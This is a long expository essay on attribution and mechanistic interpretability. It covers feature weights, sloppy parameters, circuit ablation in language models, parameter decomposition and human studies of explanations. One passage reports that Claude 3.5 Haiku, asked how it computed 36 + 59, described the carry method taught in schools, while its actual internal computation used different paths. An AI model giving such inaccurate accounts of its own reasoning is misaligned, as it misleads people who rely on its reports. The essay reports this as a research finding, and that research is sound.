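Suppose two sensors both measure the signal exactly. Then the models x₁, x₂, ½x₁ + ½x₂ and 5x₁ − 4x₂ make identical predictions, so the data can't distinguish them and the weights depend on the training procedure. Lasso, a common procedure, penalises the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, which is 1 for each of the first three models. With real data, small accidental differences between the sensors determine which gets the weight, and Lasso tends to keep one of a correlated group and drop the rest. Elastic Net also penalises the squares of the weights, which add up to 1 if one sensor gets all the weight and ½ if the sensors share it equally, so it favours equal weights. Chen and colleagues found that switching to Elastic Net spread the credit among correlated genes without any change to the attribution method.

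Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence for any particular weights, as with Dawes's crude weights. A gene that Lasso dropped may be as closely involved in the disease as the one it kept.

The models still differ in ways that matter to an engineer. If sensor 2 gets stuck at zero, the first model is unaffected, the second is useless, and the fourth gives readings five times too high. Their weights correctly describe these risks, but they don't show which sensor is the better indicator of the signal.

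Scientists can reduce the role of chance by training several models. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) compares averaging the models before measuring importance with averaging the importance scores of separate models. For the retraining method, the error in the score depends on the square of the model's error, and averaging the models reduces that error directly. For the method that substitutes plausible values, the two kinds of averaging are equivalent in theory, apart from smaller effects. Neither kind of averaging can show which of two identical inputs is responsible for the outcome.

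### From association to cause

Freiesleben and colleagues set out four steps for learning about the world from a model, using school grades in Portugal as an example. First, the researcher defines the quantity of interest, here the average maths grade of students with a given grade in Portuguese. Second, the researcher shows that a perfect model and knowledge of how the inputs are distributed would be enough to calculate it. Third, the researcher estimates it from the real model and data. Fourth, the researcher works out how uncertain the estimate is.

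In a simple regression on Portuguese grades alone, each extra point goes with 0.77 more points in maths, on a scale of 0 to 20. A neural network that uses 31 facts about each student cuts the average squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but its individual parameters can't be interpreted this way. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore average the network's predictions over students who share a Portuguese grade. The curve rises only between grades of about 8 and 17, and they warn that very few students scored below 8.

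Ewald and colleagues prove that a non-zero permutation importance shows that an input is associated with the target if the input is independent of the other inputs among cases with the same target value. The two sensors don't meet this condition because they share the same noise whatever the signal is. A score of zero doesn't rule out an association, since the model may not have learned it. According to the documentation for the software package *xplainfi* (2026), its scores measure how much a model relies on an input under a particular kind of disturbance, and are not general measures of statistical dependence.

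Estimating an association well doesn't make it causal. The 0.77 figure doesn't show that extra Portuguese lessons would improve anyone's maths, because a supportive home might raise both grades. Freiesleben and colleagues say that, without further assumptions, their approach reveals only associations. Sarpong and Commey add that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which people seldom state and which hold even less often.

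The two-sensor example shows what those assumptions have to cover. Editing the reading from sensor 2 changes the model's output but not the signal. Editing the reading from sensor 1 doesn't change the signal either, although that sensor's activation pattern is correctly 1, because the reading is an effect of the signal. Reducing the noise at its source changes both readings but not the output. To predict the result of any of these changes, we need to know what influences what, and the weights don't contain that information.

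Double machine learning, an established technique, can estimate an average causal effect without bias, but only if the researcher has measured everything that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Advising individuals is harder, and Haufe, Wilming and colleagues cite a proof by Karimi and colleagues that recommending effective changes generally requires perfect knowledge of the causal system, which observation alone can't provide. Karimi and colleagues have also developed methods that work with partial knowledge.

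Cheon and colleagues' model refused the applicant with three loans but would approve the same applicant with two. The applicant could therefore gain approval by merging two of the loans into one. But if the total debt and monthly payments stayed the same, the applicant might be no more likely to repay.

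## Does finding the parts that matter show how a system works?

An analyst can also weight the parts inside a system, either by changing a parameter and measuring how much the output changes, or by disabling a part, such as a transistor or an artificial neuron, and seeing what stops working. The best evidence for comparing understanding to an intuitive sense of weights comes from scientific models with dozens of parameters, most of which can be badly wrong without making the predictions inaccurate.

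### Stiff and sloppy combinations

Suppose a sample contains equal amounts of two radioactive substances, and the total left at time t is

y = e^(−θ₁t) + e^(−θ₂t),

where the parameters θ₁ and θ₂ are the rates of decay. If both rates are 1, the total at time 1 is 0.736. Raising either rate to 1.1 lowers the total to 0.701, so each rate seems to matter. But raising one rate to 1.1 and lowering the other to 0.9 gives 0.739, a change only about a tenth as large.

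When the two rates are equal, the slope of y with respect to each rate is −t · e^(−θt) at every time t. To first order, changes in the rates therefore affect the output only through their sum. The effect of moving the rates apart depends on the square of the change, which is tiny if the change is small.

The Fisher information matrix is the standard tool for finding such combinations. If every measurement of y has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the matrix's entry for parameters i and j is

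gᵢⱼ = Σ (∂y/∂θᵢ) · (∂y/∂θⱼ) / σ²,

where the sum runs over all the measurements. In our example the two slopes are identical, so all four entries equal the same number, S. Someone who looked only at the entries for each rate by itself would see S twice and conclude that both rates are equally important.

The matrix's eigenvectors show which combinations matter. They are the directions that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. Raising both rates together, (1, 1), has an eigenvalue of S + S = 2S, while raising one and lowering the other, (1, −1), has an eigenvalue of S − S = 0. Physicists call combinations with large eigenvalues stiff and those with small ones sloppy. A combination whose eigenvalue is a hundred times smaller takes a hundred times as much data to measure equally well. The eigenvalues can also differ greatly when the rates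 are unequal. With rates of 1 and 2 and continuous measurement, the larger eigenvalue is 32 times the smaller.

In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007), Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues for 17 published models of processes such as metabolism, cell division and the body clock. The models had from about ten to more than 200 parameters, and all were sloppy. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so a change along the sloppiest combination of parameters had to be over 1,000 times as large as a change along the stiffest to have the same effect.

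Sloppy models can still predict well. In earlier work that Gutenkunst and colleagues describe, researchers used 68 measurements to fit a 48-parameter model of how cells respond to growth factors. The fit left every parameter uncertain by a factor of more than 50, but the model still made usefully precise predictions about the effects of intervening on the cell, and experiments confirmed some of them. The data had constrained the stiff combinations of parameters, and the other combinations had little effect on the predictions.

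So a person could understand this cell intuitively while knowing almost nothing about its individual parameters. But a list with one weight per parameter would not give anyone that understanding, because the stiff combinations usually mix many parameters and the eigenvalues decrease gradually, with no clear boundary between what matters and what doesn't. Measuring the parameters one by one also works much less well than fitting them all at once, because a single imprecise measurement can spoil a prediction.

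### Why simple theories work

*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) argues that simple theories succeed in physics for the same reason. For example, how ink spreads in water depends on only a few combinations of the microscopic details, so we can predict it without knowing the shape of a water molecule.

One of their examples is a model of particles that hop along a line. Seven parameters give the chances that a particle stays put or hops one, two or three places in either direction. If we observe the particles after one step, all seven parameters are equally important. After several steps, the observations depend mainly on whether the number of particles is growing, which way they drift and how fast they spread, and the finer details become increasingly hard to recover.

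Comparing two simpler rules shows what happens to those details. Under the first rule, a particle always hops one place, left or right with equal probability. Under the second, it stays put three-quarters of the time and otherwise hops two places, again left or right with equal probability. Both rules give a single hop a variance of 1. After one hop, the rules are easy to tell apart because a particle following the first is never where it started. After 100 hops, both rules give a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 and an 8.0% chance that the particle is back at the start.

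Machta and colleagues found something similar in a model of magnetism with 13 parameters. As they looked at fewer and fewer atoms, only two combinations of parameters stayed important, and these correspond to the temperature and the external magnetic field.

In both examples, the sloppiness appears only when the observations are coarse. Which parameter combinations are stiff depends on the observations as well as the model, just as a Sobol index depends on the assumed range as well as the system. *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* (White, Tolman and colleagues, 2016) points out that adding a new kind of experiment to pin down the sloppy parameters can make the model fit badly, because different mechanisms matter in different experiments and the new one may depend on details the model leaves out.

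*Invariance before structure* (2026) applies the same idea to artificial neural networks, and suggests that it explains why networks with different designs and starting points come to represent things in similar ways. But if the large-scale behaviour depends on so little of the detail, we can't learn much about the detail from it. *Identification of neutral biochemical network models from time series data* notes that models with different wiring can produce the same behaviour, and that this doesn't harm their predictions. It is still a problem for someone who wants to know the wiring.

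### Breaking a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I. A simulation of its 3,510 transistors is accurate enough to run the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to one part of its brain. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent by forcing one transistor at a time to stay switched on and checking whether each game still got far enough to draw its first frame. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

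| Games that no longer started | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

The transistors behind these results form simple units such as adders, which every program can use, so they aren't specific to Donkey Kong or Space Invaders. Suppose a fault makes an adder give the wrong answer only for 1 + 1. Only games that need this sum before their first frame will fail to start. The result depends on the game as much as on the transistor, so Jonas and Kording doubt that it would hold for other games.

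Electrical engineering students learn instead that the processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, switches on the units needed to carry it out, stores the result and moves on to the next instruction. This account leaves out individual transistors almost entirely. But unlike the counts in the table, it lets anyone who also knows the list of instructions work out what the chip will do with a program it has never run.

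More data did not solve the problem. Jonas and Kording also recorded the activity of every transistor and found some whose activity closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of the five shown in the paper was directly involved in setting that brightness.

The test was crude, with a yes-or-no result that covered only the start of each game. Jonas and Kording think that damaging transistors would be more informative if the experimenter also controlled the code, for instance by making the chip repeat the same arithmetic operation. It would also help to know that processors contain adders, so that one could look for them. They needed some idea of what the parts might be doing before they could learn much from breaking them.

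*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* had made a similar point in 2014 with a story about a researcher who examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. Those with no picture all have damage to the video card, so the video card must be necessary for the picture. This kind of finding would help someone repair a computer, but it doesn't explain how a video card produces a picture.

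### Removing parts of a neural network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithms that neural networks have learned. They have the control that Jonas and Kording wanted. They can choose the input, record everything that happens inside the network, and change any part of it. Many of their experiments use ablation, which means removing or disabling a part to see what changes. They use the word "circuit" for the set of parts that a network needs for a task.

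Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, describe two ways to find one. The direct way is to remove connections one after another and keep those whose removal makes the network worse at the task. This is slow even for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which has about 32,500 connections between its main parts. The faster way is to estimate every removal from the slopes:

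effect of removal ≈ (actual activity − replacement) × slope.

This is gradient times input again, applied to internal parts, and one pass backwards through the network supplies all the slopes.

The estimate can be badly wrong where the response has levelled off. An attention head in a language model turns scores into shares that add up to 1, and these set how much information it takes from each earlier word. With two words and scores of 10 and 0, the first word gets a share of 0.99995. The slope there is about 0.000045, so the formula predicts that cutting the score from 10 to 0 will lower the share by less than 0.0005. The share actually falls by about 0.5, roughly 1,100 times the predicted drop.

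Ablation also needs a replacement for the missing activity, which raises the same problem as choosing a baseline. The researcher may use zero, or the part's activity on some other input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that these two methods disagreed completely about the same neurons. To see how they can differ, suppose c in the machine y = a + b · c is an internal part whose activity is always 1. Setting c to zero stops b from affecting the display. Replacing c with its activity on another input changes nothing, because that activity is also 1. The first result shows that the machine needs c, and the second shows that c doesn't carry information about the input.

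A network may also compensate when a part is removed. One standard test has a model complete a sentence like "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave the milk to", where the answer is "Anna". In GPT-2, certain attention heads normally copy the right name into the answer. If researchers remove them, other heads that had been mostly inactive do the copying instead. A later study named this the hydra effect. Because an ablation score measures how much performance drops without a part, it can be far lower than the part's usual contribution. Ablation can also overstate a part's importance when two parts cancel each other out, because removing either one does damage even though removing both does none.

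### Taking the parameters apart

Engineers designed the division of a network into neurons and attention heads, and what the network has learned may not be divided the same way. In 2025, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method that looks for better divisions in the parameters themselves. It splits the parameters into components that add up to the original network, with only a few needed for each input. This method was slow and depended heavily on its settings, so Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced it with one that takes less compute and is more reliable. Their method tests components by removing random amounts of them.

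Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete language model, though a small one with 67 million parameters. They write each table of parameters W as a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … ,

where v₁ picks out one pattern in the incoming activity and u₁ is the pattern that the piece adds to the result. Training found nearly 10,000 pieces that the model uses at all, of which it needs about 205 at any point in a text.

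The components that an input doesn't need must be removable in any combination, not just all at once. Without this rule, one could invent a separate component for every training example, make it produce the right answer there, and call it unimportant everywhere else. These components would reproduce the network's outputs perfectly but would only be a list of memorised answers. To enforce the rule, the researchers train with an adversary, a procedure that searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant components whose removal does the most damage.

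The decomposition passes this test only in part. When random amounts of the unimportant pieces are removed, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 27% of its training. The adversary could shift the model's predictions by 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and by 40 after 320 steps, on a scale where 0 means no change. So removing certain combinations of "unimportant" pieces wrecks the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much resistance to the adversary to demand, because even a correct decomposition may fail if the adversary exploits tiny amounts of interference between pieces.

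A stronger test of understanding is whether someone can use it to change the system. The researchers found a part of the model that it uses to finish emoticons and edited it by hand so that the model would finish them with an "o". Compared with this manual edit, ordinary fine-tuning on ten examples disturbed the nearby text less but other text more, and fine-tuning on 947 examples disturbed both less. The researchers describe the example as cherry-picked, but it is still some evidence of understanding, because they predicted the effect of changing the parameters from an account of what those parameters do.

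### Tracing a calculation

Another approach traces how parts influence one another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers first trained a substitute for them with 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable idea such as Texas or a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, in which the nodes are active features and the lines show how strongly each feature influences others. They then removed the nodes and lines that contributed little.

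When the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues treated this path as a hypothesis and tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a large score for Texas, because the experiment confirmed what the Texas features contribute to the answer.

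The graph for 36 + 59 shows two parallel calculations. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other uses a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. A person who relied on that description would misunderstand how the model reached 95. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to calculate in one way and learned to explain calculations by imitating the explanations in its training data.

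The model also uses the feature for 6 plus 9 in text that doesn't ask for a sum. In a reference to volume 36 of a journal, it uses the feature to work out that the year of publication ends in 5. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. Knowing the mechanism let the researchers predict the effect of a change in a very different situation from the one where they had found it.

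Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in these successful cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

A more basic limitation is that the lines in a graph show how strongly one node influences another but not the function that connects them, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out about the similar graphs they draw for their own pieces. With every dial at 1, the machines y = a + b · c and y = a + b + c − 1 both display 2, and each dial has a slope of 1, so their graphs of slopes would be identical. But if we set b and c to 0, the first machine displays 1 and the second 0. The graph can't replace the model, because nobody could calculate the output from it.

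### Several mechanisms for one behaviour

Hoffman's paramorphic models matched a judge's verdicts without revealing how the judge reached them. Researchers can look inside a neural network, which might reveal how it reaches its outputs. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check a very large number of possible explanations.

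One network with two inputs and two layers of three neurons had learned to output 1 when exactly one input was 1. There are different ways to calculate this. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for parts of the network that could do the job with everything else removed. They found 85, and on average there were 536 consistent ways to interpret the neurons in each as logical steps. Then they worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps. To count as a match, a change to the neurons had to have the same effect on the output as a change to the step. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for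 both algorithms, so even by intervening inside the network they could not determine which algorithm it used.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose with network size, from 38 with two neurons in each layer to 910,000 with five, and no network of any size had exactly one. Networks that had to learn several functions at once had fewer interpretations. This suggests that part of the ambiguity comes from the task, because a function with only four possible pairs of inputs gives an investigator little to test an explanation against.

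The same problem occurs in language models, which have far more inputs. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for sets of connections that could complete the sentences about Anna and Ben with all other connections set to zero. They penalised the search for reusing connections it had already found. The two sets they describe in most detail contain 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96. With either set, the model produces the right name every time.

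Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has several mechanisms that can each support the task independently, but another of their results makes this less clear. When they removed either set and kept everything else, accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing between the two names, although more than nine-tenths of the other set was still in place. A set that works when the rest of the network is silent apparently may not work when the rest is active. The search had also rewarded sets whose removal did damage. Chen and colleagues found a set of just three connections that was enough for the task, but there are more than five trillion ways to choose three connections from 32,500. Some of the sets they found may show what the network could do under unusual conditions rather than what it normally does.

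Other recent studies also find that circuits are often not unique, though with more varied results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different structures in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. It argues that these are interchangeable versions of the same function, so circuits that differ may still share a mechanism. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of certain groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and rarer when it was high. Standard methods can also merge different mechanisms into one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) mixed examples of two tasks that a model handles differently, and these methods returned a single circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour well.

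How much this matters depends on what someone wants from an explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same results, and physicists don't have to choose between them. On a pragmatic view, an explanation of a network is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. But two explanations that fit every test so far may still predict different results for the next intervention, and then at most one of them will be right.

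### Which parts?

All of these methods depend on what the researcher counts as a part. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for circuits in five language models on six tasks, first using large parts (attention heads and whole blocks of neurons) and then single neurons. The circuits of large parts were consistent within a task, and removing them substantially hurt performance. However, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing its own. Like the adders in the microprocessor, the parts were necessary for the task but not specific to it. Circuits of single neurons were more specific to a task but much less consistent within it.

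Lindsey and colleagues replaced neurons with features because they considered neurons too hard to interpret. More recently, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders, a popular kind of learned substitute. Neurons are also part of the original model, so using them avoids any mismatch between the model and a substitute.

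Attention heads seem less suitable as units. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the pieces of attention with a recognisable function, such as attending to the previous word, are usually spread across several heads. Removing one head at a time might therefore have little effect, even if the heads together perform the whole function.

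## Do people who are shown attributions grasp the system better?

The proofs and counterexamples show how little an attribution score guarantees, but they don't settle how useful the scores are to people. A loan officer who knows the business might draw useful conclusions that a list of weights doesn't support on its own, and someone else might misread an accurate list. To find out, researchers give people explanations and test what they can then do. In most of these experiments, people predict the system's output, either for a new case (forward simulation) or for an altered version of a case they have just seen (counterfactual simulation). In others, they try to spot the system's errors.

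Tests that ask people to predict a model's output are easy to design badly. A LIME explanation often comes with the model's estimated probability, so people can read the prediction from that. If the model is usually right, people can also score well just by giving the right answers themselves.

### Predicting the output

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed an experiment that avoids both problems. They tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used facts about a person to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

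In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again, so any improvement had to come from what the explanations had taught them about the model. The model was wrong on half the cases in this test, so knowing the right answers didn't help. In the counterfactual test, the students predicted the model's output for an altered case, first without and then with an explanation of its original prediction.

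LIME raised accuracy on the income model by 11 percentage points (margin of error 9), from an average of about 71%. On the film reviews it added only 1 point (margin of error 10). None of the other four methods, including one that combined all the rest, clearly helped on either dataset. However, a method that compares each case with a typical example added about 10 points on the counterfactual tests. Even LIME's gain on the income model is tentative, because Hase and Bansal made ten comparisons of this kind. If no method worked, there would still be a roughly 13% chance of at least one result as good as LIME's.

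One of their failures involved a review that called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", which the model classified as positive. When "bittersweet" was changed to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", the model switched to negative. LIME had given each of the three replaced words a weight below 0.04, next to a constant of 0.91, so a student who trusted the weights would have expected no change. After seeing explanations, the students predicted the model's output correctly 7 times out of 13 in this case.

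### Where to look and what to look for

Experiments with images suggest when attributions are likely to help. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online to learn to predict the answers of image classifiers. Each person studied three batches of five images with the classifier's answers, and after each batch predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images. Most people also saw a map of the important pixels while studying, but nobody saw one during the tests. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three tests.

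| Map shown while studying | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Map made without the classifier | 59 | 77 | 56 |
| Plain gradient | 66 | 85 | 60 |
| SmoothGrad | 74 | 85 | 56 |
| GradCAM | 82 | 83 | 54 |

The husky classifier had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass, and ignore the animal. A map that highlights the background reveals this, because viewers can see the snow there. With the foxes, none of the six methods tested did reliably better than no map. Colin and colleagues think this is because a map shows where to look but not what to look for. If it highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the viewer still has to work out whether the classifier is responding to their width, shape or something else.

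They supported this by measuring how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that the maps helped less when the regions were more alike. But the comparison covers only three tasks, which also differed in other ways, so it is better evidence that the maps' usefulness varies than that similarity causes the variation. The popular test of deleting the highest-scoring pixels did not predict which maps would help people.

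Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, precisely separated "where" from "what". Their 200 participants looked at line graphs, each containing either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) among random ups and downs of about the same size. A heatmap marked the place that mattered, but participants had to work out that the answer depended on whether the line went up or down there. They practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more with heatmaps but no feedback. The researchers had fixed the answers in advance instead of using a real AI, so they knew exactly what a correct heatmap looked like and could shift it by a chosen amount.

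People with fully correct heatmaps made the right prediction 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 62.5% when the heatmap overlapped with 85% of the right region, 54% at 70% overlap, and 52.5% at 55%. The drop from 69% to 62.5% was too small for the experiment to confirm. The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so the low scores may have occurred because the shifted heatmaps contained too little information or because they drew attention to the wrong place.

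The 69% average combines people who had found the rule with people who were nearly guessing. Of the 51 people with correct heatmaps, 23 got at least 80% of their predictions right. When asked what the AI was looking for, 12 of these 23 described the rule correctly, 9 described a different one, and 2 reported no pattern. Baer and colleagues note that some may have found the rule hard to put into words. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the coloured region and not the line underneath it, much like the *CoAX* participants who learned patterns in the importance scores and ignored the attributes' values.

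### Seeing the weights and missing the mistake

A heatmap leaves a lot for the viewer to work out, but the weights of a linear model show exactly how any change to the inputs would change its output. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing such weights helps. In four experiments, 3,800 people used a linear model to help them estimate the prices of flats in New York. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, but some people had a model that used only two of these facts, while others had one that used all eight. Only some participants could see the weights. The researchers chose ordinary flats for which both models gave the same price.

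People who saw the two-input model with its weights were the best at guessing what it would predict. Those who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind even the people who saw no weights. So visible weights can help people predict a model, but only if there are few enough to use.

Being able to predict the model did not make people better at catching its mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not. In the third, everyone wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model's, and the difference disappeared. It came back in the fourth, but only among people who got no message pointing out the odd combination of rooms.

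Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights overloaded people, who then overlooked what was strange about the flat. The fourth experiment fits this explanation, although the message also told people where the problem was. Another reason weights might not help is that noticing the mistake requires knowing that a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom flat. The model lacks this housing-market interaction, so nobody could learn about it from the model's weights.

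For ordinary flats, people with any version of the model estimated prices more accurately than people without one, but they would have done better still by accepting the model's predictions.

### Looking for an unknown flaw

People who check a model usually don't know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recreated this situation by planting flaws in models. In one task, a classifier estimated a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. They added a hospital's tag to all the training images of children who had not reached puberty, and the classifier learned to rely on the tag.

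Attribution maps highlighted the tag in images that contained it, even when the classifier was sound and ignored tags. The researchers compared each map with an ideal map of the tag alone, on a scale where 1 means identical. For a similar task with pictures of dogs, SmoothGrad's maps scored 0.76 when the classifier relied on the tag and 0.73 when it did not. Reliance on a blurred background was even harder to find, because a blur has no distinct shape for a map to highlight. Real flaws can also lack a distinct shape. For example, Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner.

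In one experiment, 200 people rated how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who saw only a flawed classifier's predictions gave it a median of 4. Those who also saw SmoothGrad maps, but had no warning about possible flaws, gave it a median of 3. The maps seem to have made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject it. With or without a warning, SmoothGrad users gave a sound classifier a median of 4 and the flawed one a median of 3. The only group to reject the flawed classifier, with a median of 2, had both a warning and TCAV, a method that scores the influence of a concept the user chooses in advance.

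*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggests in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown flaws after all. But it scores the explanation methods themselves, and a method can produce different maps for flawed and sound models without people noticing the difference.

### Explanations of language models

A language model's input can be thousands of words long, and its output is text instead of a single number. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested which explanations help to predict such a model. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, saw a passage, a question and one model's answer. It then predicted that model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The figures below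 show how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of answers GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

| Explanation of the first answer | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|
| The most important word or short phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| The most important sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The model's own explanation, written after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The model's reasoning, written before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |

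The size of the unit matters, because a single word, even one with a high score, gives the reader little idea of how the model used it. Rewriting the attribution as a more fluent sentence added only about 2 points.

It is less clear what the predictor learned from the explanations that worked. Reasoning written by Llama added 24.0 points to predictions of Llama's answers and an average of 18.2 points to predictions of the other two models' answers. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage, which the predictor could use to work out the right answer without learning much about Llama. When Hong and Roth instead used explanations to train a smaller model to imitate the larger one, the benefit of attributions did not carry over consistently.

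They also do not show how closely a language model's predictions match those people would make from the same explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns in its subtitle that language models used in such tests can bypass the explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested both people and language models, but with models' own explanations instead of attributions.

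### Feeling that one understands

People tend to rate their understanding of a zip or a bicycle highly. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that these ratings fall once people have tried to write out, step by step, how the thing works. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and found that it was much weaker for plain facts, such as the names of capital cities. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), Chromik and colleagues found something similar with explanations of AI systems. People who had seen the explanations felt they understood the system, but did badly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases.

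Baer and colleagues asked their participants whether they understood how the AI worked. Of those shown fully correct heatmaps, 59% said they did, as did 37% of those shown the least accurate heatmaps, although that group's predictions were barely better than guessing. Participants gave five ratings in all, and none had a correlation with their accuracy above 0.24 when averaged over the four groups. Among people shown fully correct heatmaps, the correlations were 0.28 to 0.43.

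Hase and Bansal asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model had made its prediction. Higher ratings did not reliably go with correct answers. The combined explanations received some of the highest ratings, yet on the income data they improved accuracy by only 0.3 points.

These results show that people's ratings are a poor guide to how much they have learned. They don't show that attributions always raise confidence more than accuracy, since testing that requires measuring confidence and accuracy with and without the explanation. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes such a study, which compares analysts' accuracy, confidence and speed when they review cases with and without Shapley explanations. Many studies measure only people's impressions. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding text written by a language model to visual explanations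 led people to trust the AI more and think they understood it better, but neither measure shows whether they could predict what it would do.

People can become falsely confident by filling gaps in an explanation with their own assumptions. Participants in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) mostly read feature scores correctly when asked about what the scores directly measured. But four of them also took an input's current contribution as a sign of which way to change it, though the contribution doesn't measure how the output would respond to a change. For example, if a person's income had counted against them, these participants would infer that a higher income must help. Participants also assumed that a trend they had seen for one applicant would hold for others, which is safe only if the inputs don't interact.

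### A theorem about knots

Attributions have been more useful to people who treated them as a source of ideas to test. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known case, in which researchers at the AI company DeepMind worked with mathematicians on knots (closed loops of string).

Mathematicians tell knots apart by calculating invariants, quantities that stay the same however the string moves, as long as it isn't cut. Some invariants come from algebra, including a whole number called the signature, σ. Others come from geometry. For most knots, the space around the string has a natural geometry, with a definite volume and other measurements. The mathematicians suspected that the two kinds were related but did not know how.

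They first trained a neural network to predict the signature from a list of geometric invariants. It did far better than chance, which suggested that the invariants and the signature were related. Next, they calculated how steeply the network's error changed with each input and averaged the size of this slope over many knots. Three inputs stood out, all describing the surface of a thin tube around the string. One can cut this surface open and flatten it into a parallelogram, with one side given by a real number, λ, and the other by a complex number, μ. The three inputs were λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ. A second network that received only these three numbers predicted the signature almost as well as the first.

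The attribution did not show how the three numbers fit together. The mathematicians combined them into a single quantity that has a geometric meaning, which they named the slope of the knot:

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ · Re(μ) / (Re(μ)² + Im(μ)²).

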